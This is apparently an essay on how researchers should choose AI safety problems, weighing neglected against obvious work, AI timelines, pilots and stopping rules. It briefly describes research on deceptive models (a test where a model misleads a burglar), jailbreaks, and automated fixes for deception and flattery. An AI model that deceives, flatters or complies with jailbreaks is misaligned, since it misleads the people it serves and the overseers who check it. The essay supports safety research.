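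Its best-known result concerns self-other overlap, an idea inspired by research on empathy. An AI that deceives someone has to represent what it believes separately from what the other person believes. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio trained models to have more similar internal activity when processing text about themselves and similar text about someone else. In the main test, the model has to recommend a room to a burglar who plans to steal one of two objects. Recommending the room with the cheap object counted as deception.

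After the training, the rate of deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% for one with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% for one with 78 billion. The training had little effect on the models' general abilities.

These are large effects from an intervention that takes few resources. But the scenario is simple, and a model could pass without becoming more honest. If the training blurs the model's distinction between itself and the burglar, the model may name the room it would choose if it wanted to steal something. The test also rewards the model for helping a thief, so it measures honesty separately from good judgement. Tests on models that have their own reason to deceive and haven't been trained on similar scenarios would give stronger evidence.

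Testing self-other overlap was a good decision whether or not the method eventually works, because a small team could learn something quickly from existing models. One encouraging experiment doesn't show that AE Studio is good at selecting neglected ideas. To judge that, we would need to know how many ideas it tried and how the others turned out.

### Failures among interacting AI agents

Long before companies widely used groups of AI agents, some researchers worried that agents that behave acceptably alone might behave badly together. In 2020, for instance, Critch rated multi-agent research as fairly neglected.

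Early researchers had to rely mostly on theory and simple simulations. They were betting that the danger would turn out to be real and that their work would still apply to the agents companies eventually built.

Researchers could be right about the danger and still produce nothing usable. Agent foundations produced sound theorems, but they did not explain how to make neural networks safe, and early theory about groups of agents could fall short in the same way. Early researchers may still help by giving later ones a reason to study the problem. A correct prediction that a problem will matter is therefore weaker evidence for starting early than a solution that was ready when people needed it.

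### The failures nobody remembers

All four bets became well known enough for people to argue about them, so they are a poor sample of speculative research. Suppose researchers start 100 speculative agendas and four succeed. If people remember every success but only one failure in eight, they will remember four successes and 12 failures, and the success rate will seem to be 25% when it is actually 4%.

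Outsiders can count some failures only because somebody chose to report them. MIRI, for example, kept one research programme largely private and announced in 2020 that it had mostly failed.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the same bias might affect his list of philanthropic triumphs. He thought it was limited because each funder he named would probably have been on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue, so he had not picked them from a vast pool. This argument addresses bias in the choice of funders but not in the choice of projects, since a prominent philanthropist may have backed dozens of ideas that historians ignore.

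Obvious work has forgotten failures as well. Many published jailbreak defences stopped working when attackers adapted, and few people keep count of them. But an obvious project that fails usually produces a test result, so others can at least see that it failed.

Forecasts would provide a better record than memories. Coefficient Giving already has its staff estimate the odds that a grant will succeed and track the results, and it could publish those figures for its AI safety grants. If 100 grants each had a forecast of 10%, about ten successes would suggest that the forecasts were about right, while two would suggest that they were much too optimistic.

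## When the work has to be done and who will do it

Research helps only if it arrives while people can still act on it. A ten-year project is worth little if the decisive period, when people settle how the most powerful AI systems work and who controls them, is two years away. If late results have no value, a project's expected value is the value it would have if finished on time multiplied by the probability of finishing on time.

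That chance depends on when someone expects transformative AI to arrive. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five. His median date was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. By transformative AI he means systems that could take over the world if misaligned, and that double the rate of scientific and technological progress.

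On beliefs like these, a ten-year project has roughly a 55% chance of being finished in time, so it is the better choice if, when finished in time, it would do more than 1.8 times as much good as a project that helps immediately. Someone who gives it a 5% chance would require 20 times as much good. Someone torn equally between the two views should average the chances to get 30%, and so require 3.3 times as much. Averaging the two multiples instead would give 11 and wrongly rule out many long projects.

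Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. The risk that it comes too late removes only a fifth of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

Deadlines also differ from problem to problem. A better filter against jailbreaks protects people from the day a company installs it. Methods for catching a deceptive model have to be ready before a company hands its research to models it can't check. Research on gradual disempowerment has to come before people lose the influence they need to act on it, which could happen years after AI overtakes human experts. A forecast about AI's abilities is therefore not a deadline for every problem, although companies and governments may make early decisions that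 are hard to reverse.

### Forecasts that differ by decades

One of the shortest current forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group member who expected the superhuman researcher soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029.

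A report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, changed their minds most. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the update, says METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

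METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI is the least certain step. METR stressed that it was a guess, and the public version of its report omits the evidence that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. If AI accounted for only half of the extra speed, the 1.7 would fall to about 1.45.

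Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In an April and May survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast recorded in July, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

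These forecasts concern different events. The panel's definition of AGI requires one system to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A company could replace its AI researchers with AI years before any product met that standard. For many safety problems, that replacement matters more than AGI, because from then on AI would be designing its own successors.

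Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The panel's answers also predate METR's report. But Todd's comparison covers a short period in which progress was fast, and it can't show whether AI research will keep accelerating once AI does most of it.

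Someone choosing a project can take both groups seriously. Ord recommends that the world at large do more to prepare for early arrival, because people would be least ready for it. He also suspects that professionals who already work on AI risk give too little weight to projects that need five years or more. The November forecast weakens his case for these longer projects but does not overturn it, because nearly all their value comes from the possibility that the forecast is wrong.

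### Problems that become obvious without help

The pace of progress also affects who else will work on a problem. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris argued that if AI improves gradually, many problems will become obvious before they become catastrophic, because weaker systems will show milder versions of them. Other people will then start working on these problems, so people who start early should choose ones that will still be neglected later.

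Suppose two problems each have ten researchers and a deadline in five years. The first becomes obvious after three years and then has 300 researchers, so it receives 630 researcher-years in total. Nobody else notices the second, so it receives only 50. If the problems matter equally and returns diminish in the usual logarithmic way, one more researcher-year does almost 13 times as much good on the second, though today's headcounts don't show this difference.

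Deception by AI models has followed the path Shlegeris described, moving from a mostly hypothetical worry to a reason for holding back a release. Jailbreaks were never likely to stay hidden, because users find them and post them online. Gradual disempowerment may become only partly obvious, because voters would notice if AI took their jobs but might not notice that their votes mattered less.

The argument depends on how much time passes between the first visible symptoms and the real danger. If the 300 researchers have only three months instead of two years, and the deadline comes earlier as a result, they add 75 researcher-years and the total falls from 630 to 105. An early researcher-year is then worth six times as much. If AI speeds up its own development, early researchers can rely less on others joining later.

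It also requires predicting what other people will notice, which is harder than predicting what AI will be able to do. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that one of the AI Futures forecasters wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions held up, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Whether companies, voters and funders will care about a problem is a political and cultural question, so a researcher who skips a problem because they are sure others will take it up is relying on a kind of forecast that people make badly.

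### When an hour of work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked how the value of work depends on when people do it. His main reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will be useful. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI might find out afterwards that another danger was greater, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

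Four effects can make earlier work more valuable:

- Course setting: a field that is heading the wrong way gains more from turning early.
- Self-improvement: people and organisations have longer to use skills they acquire early.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting others might lead to a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some work has stages that must follow one another, as each floor of a skyscraper rests on the one below.

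Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested that people need to start only a couple of years ahead. In 2014 the median expert in one survey expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord therefore recommended spending a decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and doing more specific research in the decades after that.

That first decade is over, and recruiting is less valuable when the deadline is near. If a field grows by 25% a year, an hour of recruiting becomes about a hundred hours after 20 years, but only a little more than an hour and a half after two. A newcomer who expects the decisive period in 2028 therefore has much less reason to build a movement than Ord had, and more reason to do directly useful work.

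Nearsightedness is also less of a concern now for problems that existing systems already show, such as jailbreaks. It remains a serious concern for gradual disempowerment, because nobody knows which institutions AI will weaken first. But Ord makes an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, reveals which parts of it matter, or gives the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers. A short study of whether a measure of human influence works would qualify, whereas an elaborate plan to protect one country's parliament would be much more likely to be wasted.

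### Which research AI takes over first

One of Ord's reasons for waiting was that people might later build tools to make the work easier. AI is becoming such a tool, especially for work that a computer can check. Formal mathematical proofs are the clearest case, because software can check every step and nobody has to trust whoever wrote them.

AI can now do some alignment research when public tests can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten common model faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on public safety tests without making it less capable. The best methods also worked on a test the agents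 had not optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

Refusal training is valuable, but it is also among the first safety work that AI can do, which matters to anyone thinking of spending years on it. The agents still depended on the tests, and a model that scores well on a public test can fail against a new kind of attack. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research, as opposed to counting common failures, is "enormously challenging".

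AI may also fail to find new ideas even when it has a clear score to improve. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently discovered, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. The models had never seen this technique. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. This single comparison suggests that AI finds it easier to improve a score by trying known methods than to invent a new one.

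AI agents' abilities also vary within ordinary research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They monitor training runs well but fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. A researcher can therefore hand over part of a project today but still has to do the rest.

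### Adding to AI's work or multiplying it

How much early human research matters depends on how it combines with AI's later work. Suppose 100 researchers work for two years with little help from AI and produce 200 units of progress. In the third year AI makes each of them ten times as productive, and they produce 1,000 units. The early work is then 17% of the total.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, describes an additive model of alignment research. In this model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, people do some, AI does more, and all that matters is whether the total is large enough. The model favours anything that lengthens the productive final year or makes it safer. One extra month at the final year's rate would add 83 units of research, while a single researcher adds two units over the two early years. The post suggests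 that this reasoning lies behind work on getting safe research out of powerful AI and much campaigning for a pause.

In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge research that AI carries out. Their understanding limits how useful that research is, so early insight makes all later work more valuable. The table shows how much of the total depends on early work if the 200 early units make every later unit worth 50% more.

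| AI's help in the third year | Early share, additive | Early share, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 50% | 60% |
| Tenfold | 17% | 41% |
| Hundredfold | 2% | 34% |

Better AI makes early research almost irrelevant under the additive model, but under the multiplicative model early research accounts for about a third of the total no matter how good AI becomes. The 50% figure is only an assumption, and early research's share would shrink if AI could soon judge its own results as well as people can.

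People replying to the post disagreed about that. One commenter expected human supervision to stop being the main obstacle fairly soon. He or she would rather work on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI whose work they can't easily check, because it would let researchers use stronger models at the same risk and so help with every problem. Another commenter objected that nobody can measure that risk scientifically, because experts' estimates of the chance of doom range from 99% to almost zero. The first replied that a safety team only needs to be equally worried by two plans. That is enough to rank plans, but the team could still misjudge the risk of both.

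Another commenter found language models useful only on subjects they almost knew already, because they could quickly spot wrong answers there. For someone who can't, more AI labour may just produce more mistakes that look convincing.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues offers some evidence against the multiplicative model, because giving the agents ideas from experienced researchers as a starting point did not improve their results. But the agents did rely on people's earlier decisions about what counted as deception or a successful jailbreak, and on public tests people had built for them, such as HarmBench (2024), which measures whether models comply with harmful requests. Early researchers who build a good test may therefore multiply AI's later work even if their own solutions become obsolete.

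No such test exists for gradual disempowerment. If someone developed a reliable measure of whether citizens were losing influence, AI could later use it to compare thousands of policies. Without one, AI could write many papers on the subject, but people would struggle to tell which were right.

### Whether conceptual problems can wait for AI

Leaving the hardest problems until later seems sensible if AI will soon do most research. The sceptical notes on gradual disempowerment recommend roughly this. Waiting works only if AI becomes good at such problems in time and people can recognise a good answer.

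Dai doubts that this will happen by default. The Forethought interview discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag "dangerously behind" its abilities in coding, mathematics and science. It plausibly might, because developers can use a computer to check a proof and reward the model if it passes, but they can't check a theory of ethics this way. Rewarding whatever human judges find convincing would repeat the weakness of RLHF.

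The experiments on automated research are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. The agents succeeded most clearly where tests could score their work, but success is also easiest to see there. If an AI wrote a correct account of how philosophical reasoning works, philosophers might argue for years before accepting it.

That delay limits how much AI can help. Suppose a problem needs ten years of human work, and people spend two of those years weighing arguments and coming to trust an answer. If AI makes the other eight years of work ten times as fast, the whole problem takes 2.8 years, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't reduce that below two. To meet a 2028 deadline, someone would have to begin now, ideally with the part that AI can't speed up.

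Handing such problems to AI could also be dangerous. Chen and colleagues contrast the measurable faults they study with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to report what it knows. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that an automated researcher's errors on such tasks can go unnoticed because human judgement is flawed. A test can reveal that a filter lets through some jailbreaks, but if people adopted a mistaken theory of which powers they can safely give up, no test would reveal the error until they wanted those powers back.

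None of this means that people have to finish all conceptual work before AI can help. One commenter on the forum post proposed dividing the work that people should do first into three groups:

- problems that people must solve before they can safely use AI to speed up research;
- problems that AI will hardly speed up, such as very conceptual questions and policy;
- problems that a few years of effort could turn from hard to speed up into easy to speed up.

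The commenter's example of the third was ARC's theoretical research, but much work on gradual disempowerment could belong there too. Deciding what counts as human influence is conceptual work. Once people have agreed on a definition, AI could check it against a century of wage, tax and election records in days. Waiting has an additional drawback here because some evidence disappears. A survey of how officials make decisions before they rely on AI is possible this year but may be impossible in 2030.

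Waiting for AI to do the work on jailbreaks has a different drawback, because people can attack chatbots today. A filter that AI could build in 2028 would not help people harmed in 2027.

### When research will not be ready

Some neglected problems may take longer to solve than any plausible deadline allows, even with AI's help, and the obvious response is to try to push the deadline back. Lifland and colleagues argue that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development. They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to design its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position.

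A pause allows more research on some problems than on others. With the headcounts used earlier, a year's delay would add more than 100 researcher-years of work on safeguards against jailbreaks and perhaps 2 to 20 on gradual disempowerment. Delay and research therefore depend on each other, because a pause mostly postpones a problem that hardly anyone works on, and even a large team cannot finish if the deadline is too close.

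The additive model assumes that research will speed up in future, so a short pause is most useful once AI can do safe research but before it becomes too powerful to control. With AI making research ten times faster, a problem that would take people 30 years could be solved in a three-year pause. If AI cannot speed up the work, as Dai fears for philosophy, the same pause would leave nine-tenths of it undone. Someone who expects AI to be poor at conceptual questions therefore has to ask for a much longer pause, or start work on those questions well before the pause begins.

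Whether anyone can obtain a pause is a political question, and forecasters have mostly got such questions wrong. Ord thinks a ban on superintelligence is possible, and so is a treaty on it between the United States and China. Unlike most research, a campaign for delay can help with problems that nobody has identified yet. But if it falls just short of persuading governments, it may gain no time at all. A researcher whose skills lie in mathematics or experiments may be more useful giving campaigners and officials good evidence of what remains unsolved than joining the campaign full-time.

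## How a researcher can choose between the two

A researcher can treat the choice of a problem as a small research project. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt advises people with uncertain projects to start with whatever gives them the most information per hour. He had made little progress for over a year before he started working this way. Afterward he finished a project every four months on average, though he had changed other habits too. By the same reasoning, a researcher choosing a problem could begin with questions that a few emails could settle, because one answer may make the other questions unnecessary.

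### Six questions

1. Who would do this work otherwise? Teams and funders can often say what they expect to start in the next year. If a company would have built the same jailbreak filter three months later, the researcher has added three months of protection, not a filter. Novartis' *5 tips for making smart decisions on research projects* gives the example of a drug-research team that planned from the start to watch its competitors. It closed the project once they were too far ahead.

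2. Why do so few people work on the problem? The best people to ask are those who tried it and left. Someone who found a flaw has given others a reason to stay away, but someone whose grant ran out has not.

3. What result would change the decision? A researcher who would carry on with gradual disempowerment whatever a first study showed can't use that study to choose. The study might still be worth doing for other reasons.

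4. How soon would failure show? If no early test exists, as with a theory of how a civilisation shapes its members' goals, the researcher has to bet the whole period on today's guesses.

5. Could success do harm? This comes late because it needs a definite picture of success. New jailbreaks, for example, can help attackers before companies fix them. Stopping the project later doesn't help, because nobody can take back a published result.

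6. What can this person do that others cannot? Access to unreleased models, experience of public administration or five years of secure salary can each change which project is best. Two people can agree on every other answer and still be right to choose different problems.

### Problems that nobody knows how to attack

Published advice conflicts on whether to take up a problem before anyone knows how to approach it. In *You and Your Research* (1986), the mathematician Richard Hamming drew on thirty years at Bell Labs to explain why so few scientists make significant contributions. He called a problem important only if the scientist has "a reasonable attack" on it. Time travel would have enormous consequences, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on it while he was there, because nobody knew how to begin. He said most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything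 else when a new idea bears on one of them.

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, a post from November 2025, tsvibt gives nearly the opposite advice. tsvibt, who spent about a decade on these problems, assumes that no one is close to knowing how to solve them, and advises researchers to stay with basic questions, such as what values are, for as long as it takes. tsvibt thinks that people who discuss only neat empirical or mathematical questions will keep studying what is easy to study instead of the core problems. But tsvibt doesn't especially recommend working on the core problems, and thinks that stopping research that makes AI more capable is more important.

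Hamming's rule suits problems that can wait, such as antigravity. But if people need a solution before powerful AI arrives, somebody has to look for a way to attack the problem. Neither author offers much evidence, though. Hamming admitted that he had never asked people who did not do great work whether the struggle had been worth it, and tsvibt deliberately left the justifications out of the post.

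A researcher can partly reconcile the two by considering projects instead of whole topics. Someone interested in gradual disempowerment can already measure people's influence over particular institutions. They could keep a formal theory of disempowerment on a list of problems that still need an approach, and spend a limited amount of time looking for one.

### Trying the idea before committing

Suppose a researcher has 24 months. Obvious work does one unit of good a month beyond what others would have done anyway, so it yields 24 units. A neglected idea has a 10% chance of being workable. If it is workable, spending all 24 months on it yields 150 units, and otherwise the work yields nothing. Committing to the idea outright is worth 15 units on average, so obvious work looks better.

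But the researcher could spend the first three months on a pilot, a small trial of the idea. The pilot passes 80% of workable ideas and 20% of the rest, and it counts towards the full project if the researcher continues. A researcher who continues only after a pass faces three possible outcomes:

- The idea is workable and passes. This has an 8% chance (10% × 80%) and yields 150 units, so it adds 12 to the average.
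- The idea is unworkable but passes. This has an 18% chance (90% × 20%) and yields nothing.
- The pilot fails, which has a 74% chance. The researcher spends the remaining 21 months on obvious work, which adds 15.5.

The plan is worth 27.5 units, more than either alternative. A pass raises the chance that the idea is workable from 10% to 31%, so continuing is worth 46 units, compared with 21 for going back to obvious work. A fail lowers the chance to under 3%. The gain, called the value of information, comes entirely from being able to act differently after each result.

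A researcher who follows this plan will still, in 92% of cases, do less good than a colleague who chose obvious work from the start.

The table shows how the answer depends on the payoff and the pilot's accuracy. In every pilot, the researcher continues only after a pass.

| Plan | Payoff of 100 | Payoff of 150 | Payoff of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious work throughout | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Neglected idea throughout | 10 | 15 | 30 |
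| Pilot that passes 90% of workable ideas and 10% of others | 26.2 | 30.7 | 44.2 |
| Pilot that passes 80% and 20% | 23.5 | 27.5 | 39.5 |
| Pilot that passes 70% and 30% | 20.9 | 24.4 | 34.9 |
| Pilot that passes 60% and 40% | 18.2 | 21.2 | 30.2 |

With the original 80% and 20% pilot, obvious work is best if the payoff is below about 106 units. Above about 777, committing to the idea without a pilot is best, because the idea would be worth pursuing even if the pilot failed. If the payoff stays at 150, the pilot is the best plan when the idea's chance of being workable is between 7% and 39%.

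A pilot can also take too long to be worthwhile. The limit for this one would be just under eight months, compared with 14 months for a perfectly accurate pilot.

The margin in the original example is small. An estimate of 150 for a speculative project could easily fall below 106 after the correction for noisy estimates. A 30% chance of finishing too late would lower the 150 to 105. If one success in five did as much harm as the others do good, the average payoff would fall to 90, and obvious work would be the better choice. The example is a good reason to test promising ideas, but not to test every idea.

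Some evidence suggests that exploration helps in practice. *Exploit or Explore?*, an empirical study of how scientific laboratories allocate their resources, simulated the laboratories without exploration and found that they would have produced substantially less work and received substantially fewer citations. As in other studies of science, these measures are weak evidence of whether the work prevented harm.

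### Designing a pilot for a vague problem

The researcher needs the smallest claim that is both testable and relevant, because nobody can test in three months whether humanity will gradually lose its influence. For example, a pilot could test whether residents become less likely to get a benefits decision changed on appeal after their city starts using software to make those decisions.

This claim is far narrower than the original problem. A positive result would show that researchers can measure one kind of influence, which would make further work easier to plan, but it would not show that the larger danger is real.

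The bioengineer Michael Fischbach, who teaches a course on choosing problems, recommends deciding early which parts of an idea are fixed and which can change, according to Night Science's *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree* (2024). The researcher might fix the question of whether appeals change decisions, but stay flexible about the country and the type of benefit. That flexibility keeps one missing dataset from ending the project, and the fixed question means that results can still count against the idea.

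The next step is to put the tasks in order. If failure could show at any moment during a task, Steinhardt would start with the task that has the highest failure rate:

failure rate = −ln(chance of success) ÷ time the task takes

Suppose the pilot has three tasks, and all of them must succeed:

- getting the appeal records takes one week and has an 80% chance of success, for a rate of 0.22 a week;
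- finding officials or campaigners who would use the measure takes two weeks and has a 65% chance, for a rate of 0.22;
- checking the measure against cities where residents are known to have lost influence takes six weeks and has a 50% chance, for a rate of 0.12.

The chance that all three succeed is 26%, the same as the chance of passing in the staged example. If the researcher can detect a failure only at the end of a task, doing the tasks in this order takes 5.7 weeks on average, because the researcher often stops early. If the researcher checked the measure before looking for users, the average would be 6.6 weeks. The difference is small here, but it grows when the slow task is almost certain to succeed and a quick one is likely to fail.

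Steinhardt also recommends testing a crude version before building the real one. The researcher could ask experts to score five cities by hand to see how well the measure might work with nearly perfect information. If even the experts can't tell which residents lost influence, better software won't help. The researcher should also compare the measure with a simple count, such as how many residents file appeals, because a complicated measure isn't worth developing if it does no better.

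### Writing the stopping rule

Novartis advises teams to agree on checkpoints before a project begins, including any experiment whose failure would mean dropping the project. For the benefits pilot, the researcher might write down that the project ends after three months unless the measure meets two conditions. It must detect at least four of five known losses of influence, such as a city abolishing its independent appeals panel. It must also raise a false alarm in no more than one of five cities where nothing changed.

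A worthless measure that flagged cities by tossing a coin would meet both conditions only 3.5% of the time, while a good measure that was right 80% of the time would meet them 54% of the time. The rule rejects nearly half of the good measures, but if these were the only two possibilities and the good one had a 10% chance, the plan would still be worth 27.3 units, almost the same as before. When most ideas are bad, a strict test can be as useful as a lenient one because it saves so much time.

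Writing the rule in advance matters because people become attached to their projects. *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project* (Perignat and Fleming, 2022) warns that scientists stay on projects with a minimal chance of success because of their optimism and the time they have already spent. The researcher can make the rule harder to ignore by giving a dated copy to someone else.

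That person could be one of the outside critics. At least one critic should doubt that the problem matters, and another should know the method well. Before collecting data, the researcher should ask both what result would change their minds. If the doubter says no result would, their later criticism is less informative. If the method expert says the same, the pilot is testing the wrong claim.

Critics can also look for flaws in the idea before the pilot starts. tsvibt recommends an exercise in which people propose a way of making AI safe and then try to find the fundamental reason it cannot work. tsvibt advises beginners to practise on complete proposals, since someone who studies only one component may not notice that the difficulty has moved to another, and to refute about five before inventing their own.

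tsvibt warns just as strongly against deferring to others, especially on the background beliefs that decide what someone studies. So the critics should judge whether the evidence meets the rule, but the researcher should decide whether the problem is worth their time.

### What a failed pilot means

A failed pilot may mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard and needs more time. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Nicholas Wu (2026) models someone who faces this ambiguity and can either keep working on an existing approach or spend resources thinking of a new one. Each approach may be valid or flawed, and even a valid approach takes longer to succeed on a hard problem.

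Someone who knew how hard the problem was would never go back to an approach they had dropped, but without that knowledge, going back is sometimes the best policy. Suppose a measure based on appeals fails, and then one based on public consultations fails too. The second failure makes it more likely that the whole problem is hard, and therefore that the first measure was sound but needed more work.

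The stopping rule should therefore end a period of work without ruling out a return to the idea. *When to Quit* (2004) recommends calling the stop "just a pause" and turning to another project, which may also make stopping easier. The researcher should record why the attempt failed, so they can tell later whether better data or tools have removed the obstacle.

That record matters because one failed attempt usually rules out very little. Steinhardt describes someone who tries 0.1% of the possible versions of an approach and concludes that it doesn't work. He wants an argument for why a whole group of versions must fail, and doesn't count a loss of enthusiasm as one. tsvibt encourages people to generalise widely from a failure, but only to form a bold hypothesis that they then try to refute. For example, if appeal records prove useless because cities keep them differently, the researcher might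 guess that no measure based on local records will work, then check two other kinds of record before believing it.

INSEAD Knowledge's *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project* describes a model of how long a researcher should persist with a project that hasn't clearly failed, when they can't tell how close it is to completion. In the model, the best time to stop depends mainly on how quickly the researcher finds new projects and how quickly they usually finish one. Someone with many good ideas should therefore give up sooner than someone with few. The chance of success hardly affects the best time to stop, as long as that chance is below about 50%.

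This helps with neglected problems, because nobody knows their chance of success but most researchers know roughly how fast they themselves work. It applies once a project is under way, but the decision to start still depends on the chance of success, as the staged example shows.

Funding can encourage people to persist too long. In another part of Nicholas Wu's model, an investor supports an entrepreneur who receives only a share of the reward. The entrepreneur tries too few new approaches and spends too long on each. Under the best contract, the investor sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure. A funder could similarly promise to let researchers keep the rest of their grant if they stop on schedule and explain why.

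### Personal fit

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines fit as a person's long-term productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of other people likely to take it. It treats fit as a multiplier on the job's usual impact. It cites a study of expert performance in which the most prolific 10% of people in a field produced about half of its contributions, and the least productive half produced 15%.

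In the staged example, a researcher who is three times as productive at everything should make the same choice as before, because both options become three times as valuable. The choice changes if they are three times as productive only at obvious work. They would then do 72 units of good in 24 months of obvious work, or 63 in the 21 months after a pilot. Continuing after a pass would still be worth only 46 units, so they should skip the pilot, because they would switch to obvious work whatever the result.

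Fit is hard to predict. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* reports that the best predictors of job performance have a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.65 with it, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. It is often better to try the work, and the article suggests a series of increasingly demanding tests: a few hours of reading, conversations with people in the field, a project lasting one to four weeks, and only then a commitment of 2 to 24 months. A researcher can stop testing when the answers no longer change.

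Researchers who coordinate should also consider comparative advantage, which differs from fit. If two colleagues are both better at refusal training than at social science, the one who would lose less by switching should take the neglected social science project.

### Three researchers

A newcomer with a one-year grant has the most to learn from small tests because they know least about their own abilities, but they also need visible results by the end of the year. Suppose a year of work on jailbreaks gives them an 80% chance of funding for a second year, while the neglected project produces nothing until month 24. Obvious work is then worth 21.6 units (12 + 0.8 × 12). Assuming a failed pilot doesn't hurt their later chances, the pilot is the better plan only if funders would be at least 65% likely to renew the neglected project after the pilot passes.

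The newcomer should therefore ask funders, before starting, whether a successful pilot would be enough for a renewal. Six months of savings would also help, because a first refusal would not force them to leave. 80,000 Hours' *Advanced series* advises people more generally to make sure they can withstand failure and then aim high, though this is much easier for those who already have money.

Mentoring is another reason for most newcomers to begin with obvious work. A good supervisor can explain in ten minutes why an experiment failed, and neglected fields have few supervisors. A newcomer could take a supervised project on jailbreaks and also spend 20 hours on one of the small projects in the list by Kulveit's co-author. Neglected work may be the better start if an experienced person offers to supervise it, or if the newcomer has rare expertise to bring to it, such as from years of working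 in a benefits office.

An experienced researcher at an AI company has different advantages. They may know which safety problems are holding up a release, and they may be able to test unreleased models. Colleagues who trust their earlier work are also more likely to listen to a strange idea. These advantages are good reasons to choose a neglected problem inside the company, such as a warning sign that its tests miss, but they help much less with a study of city governments.

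Such a researcher can often afford to leave, but may give up a lot of useful work by leaving, so they can look for a way to run a pilot without resigning. In Reid's *Managing risks in research*, a researcher with more than 15 years in industry describes balancing high-risk and low-risk projects as part of a company's research strategy. A manager who accepts this might approve three months on an uncertain project, as long as the company has no commercial reason to dislike the answer. If it does, the researcher should agree in advance on what they may publish, or work on that problem elsewhere.

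A senior academic with secure funding can try several ideas in turn. Suppose they run three-month pilots until one passes, then spend another 21 months on that idea. The pilots will take almost 12 months on average, and the whole process will yield about 1.4 units a month, compared with 1 for obvious work and 1.15 for the single pilot. This assumes that every new idea is as promising as the last. If the ideas all concern one problem, repeated failures suggest that the problem is hard, and the advantage shrinks.

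An academic's reputation can attract students, collaborators and money to a neglected subject, but it can also make the academic too ambitious. Hamming thought that famous scientists find it hard to work on small problems, and so stop starting the small projects that grow into important ones. An academic who wants to explain disempowerment might do better to start by studying appeals in one city than by announcing a grand theory.

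Research far from one's previous work may also have less impact, as the study of the pivot penalty found. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) praises that study's data but says that it doesn't explore the benefits of pivoting enough, and suggests other possible explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards. The penalty is a good reason for an academic to find a collaborator who knows the new field, but not a strong reason to stay out of it.

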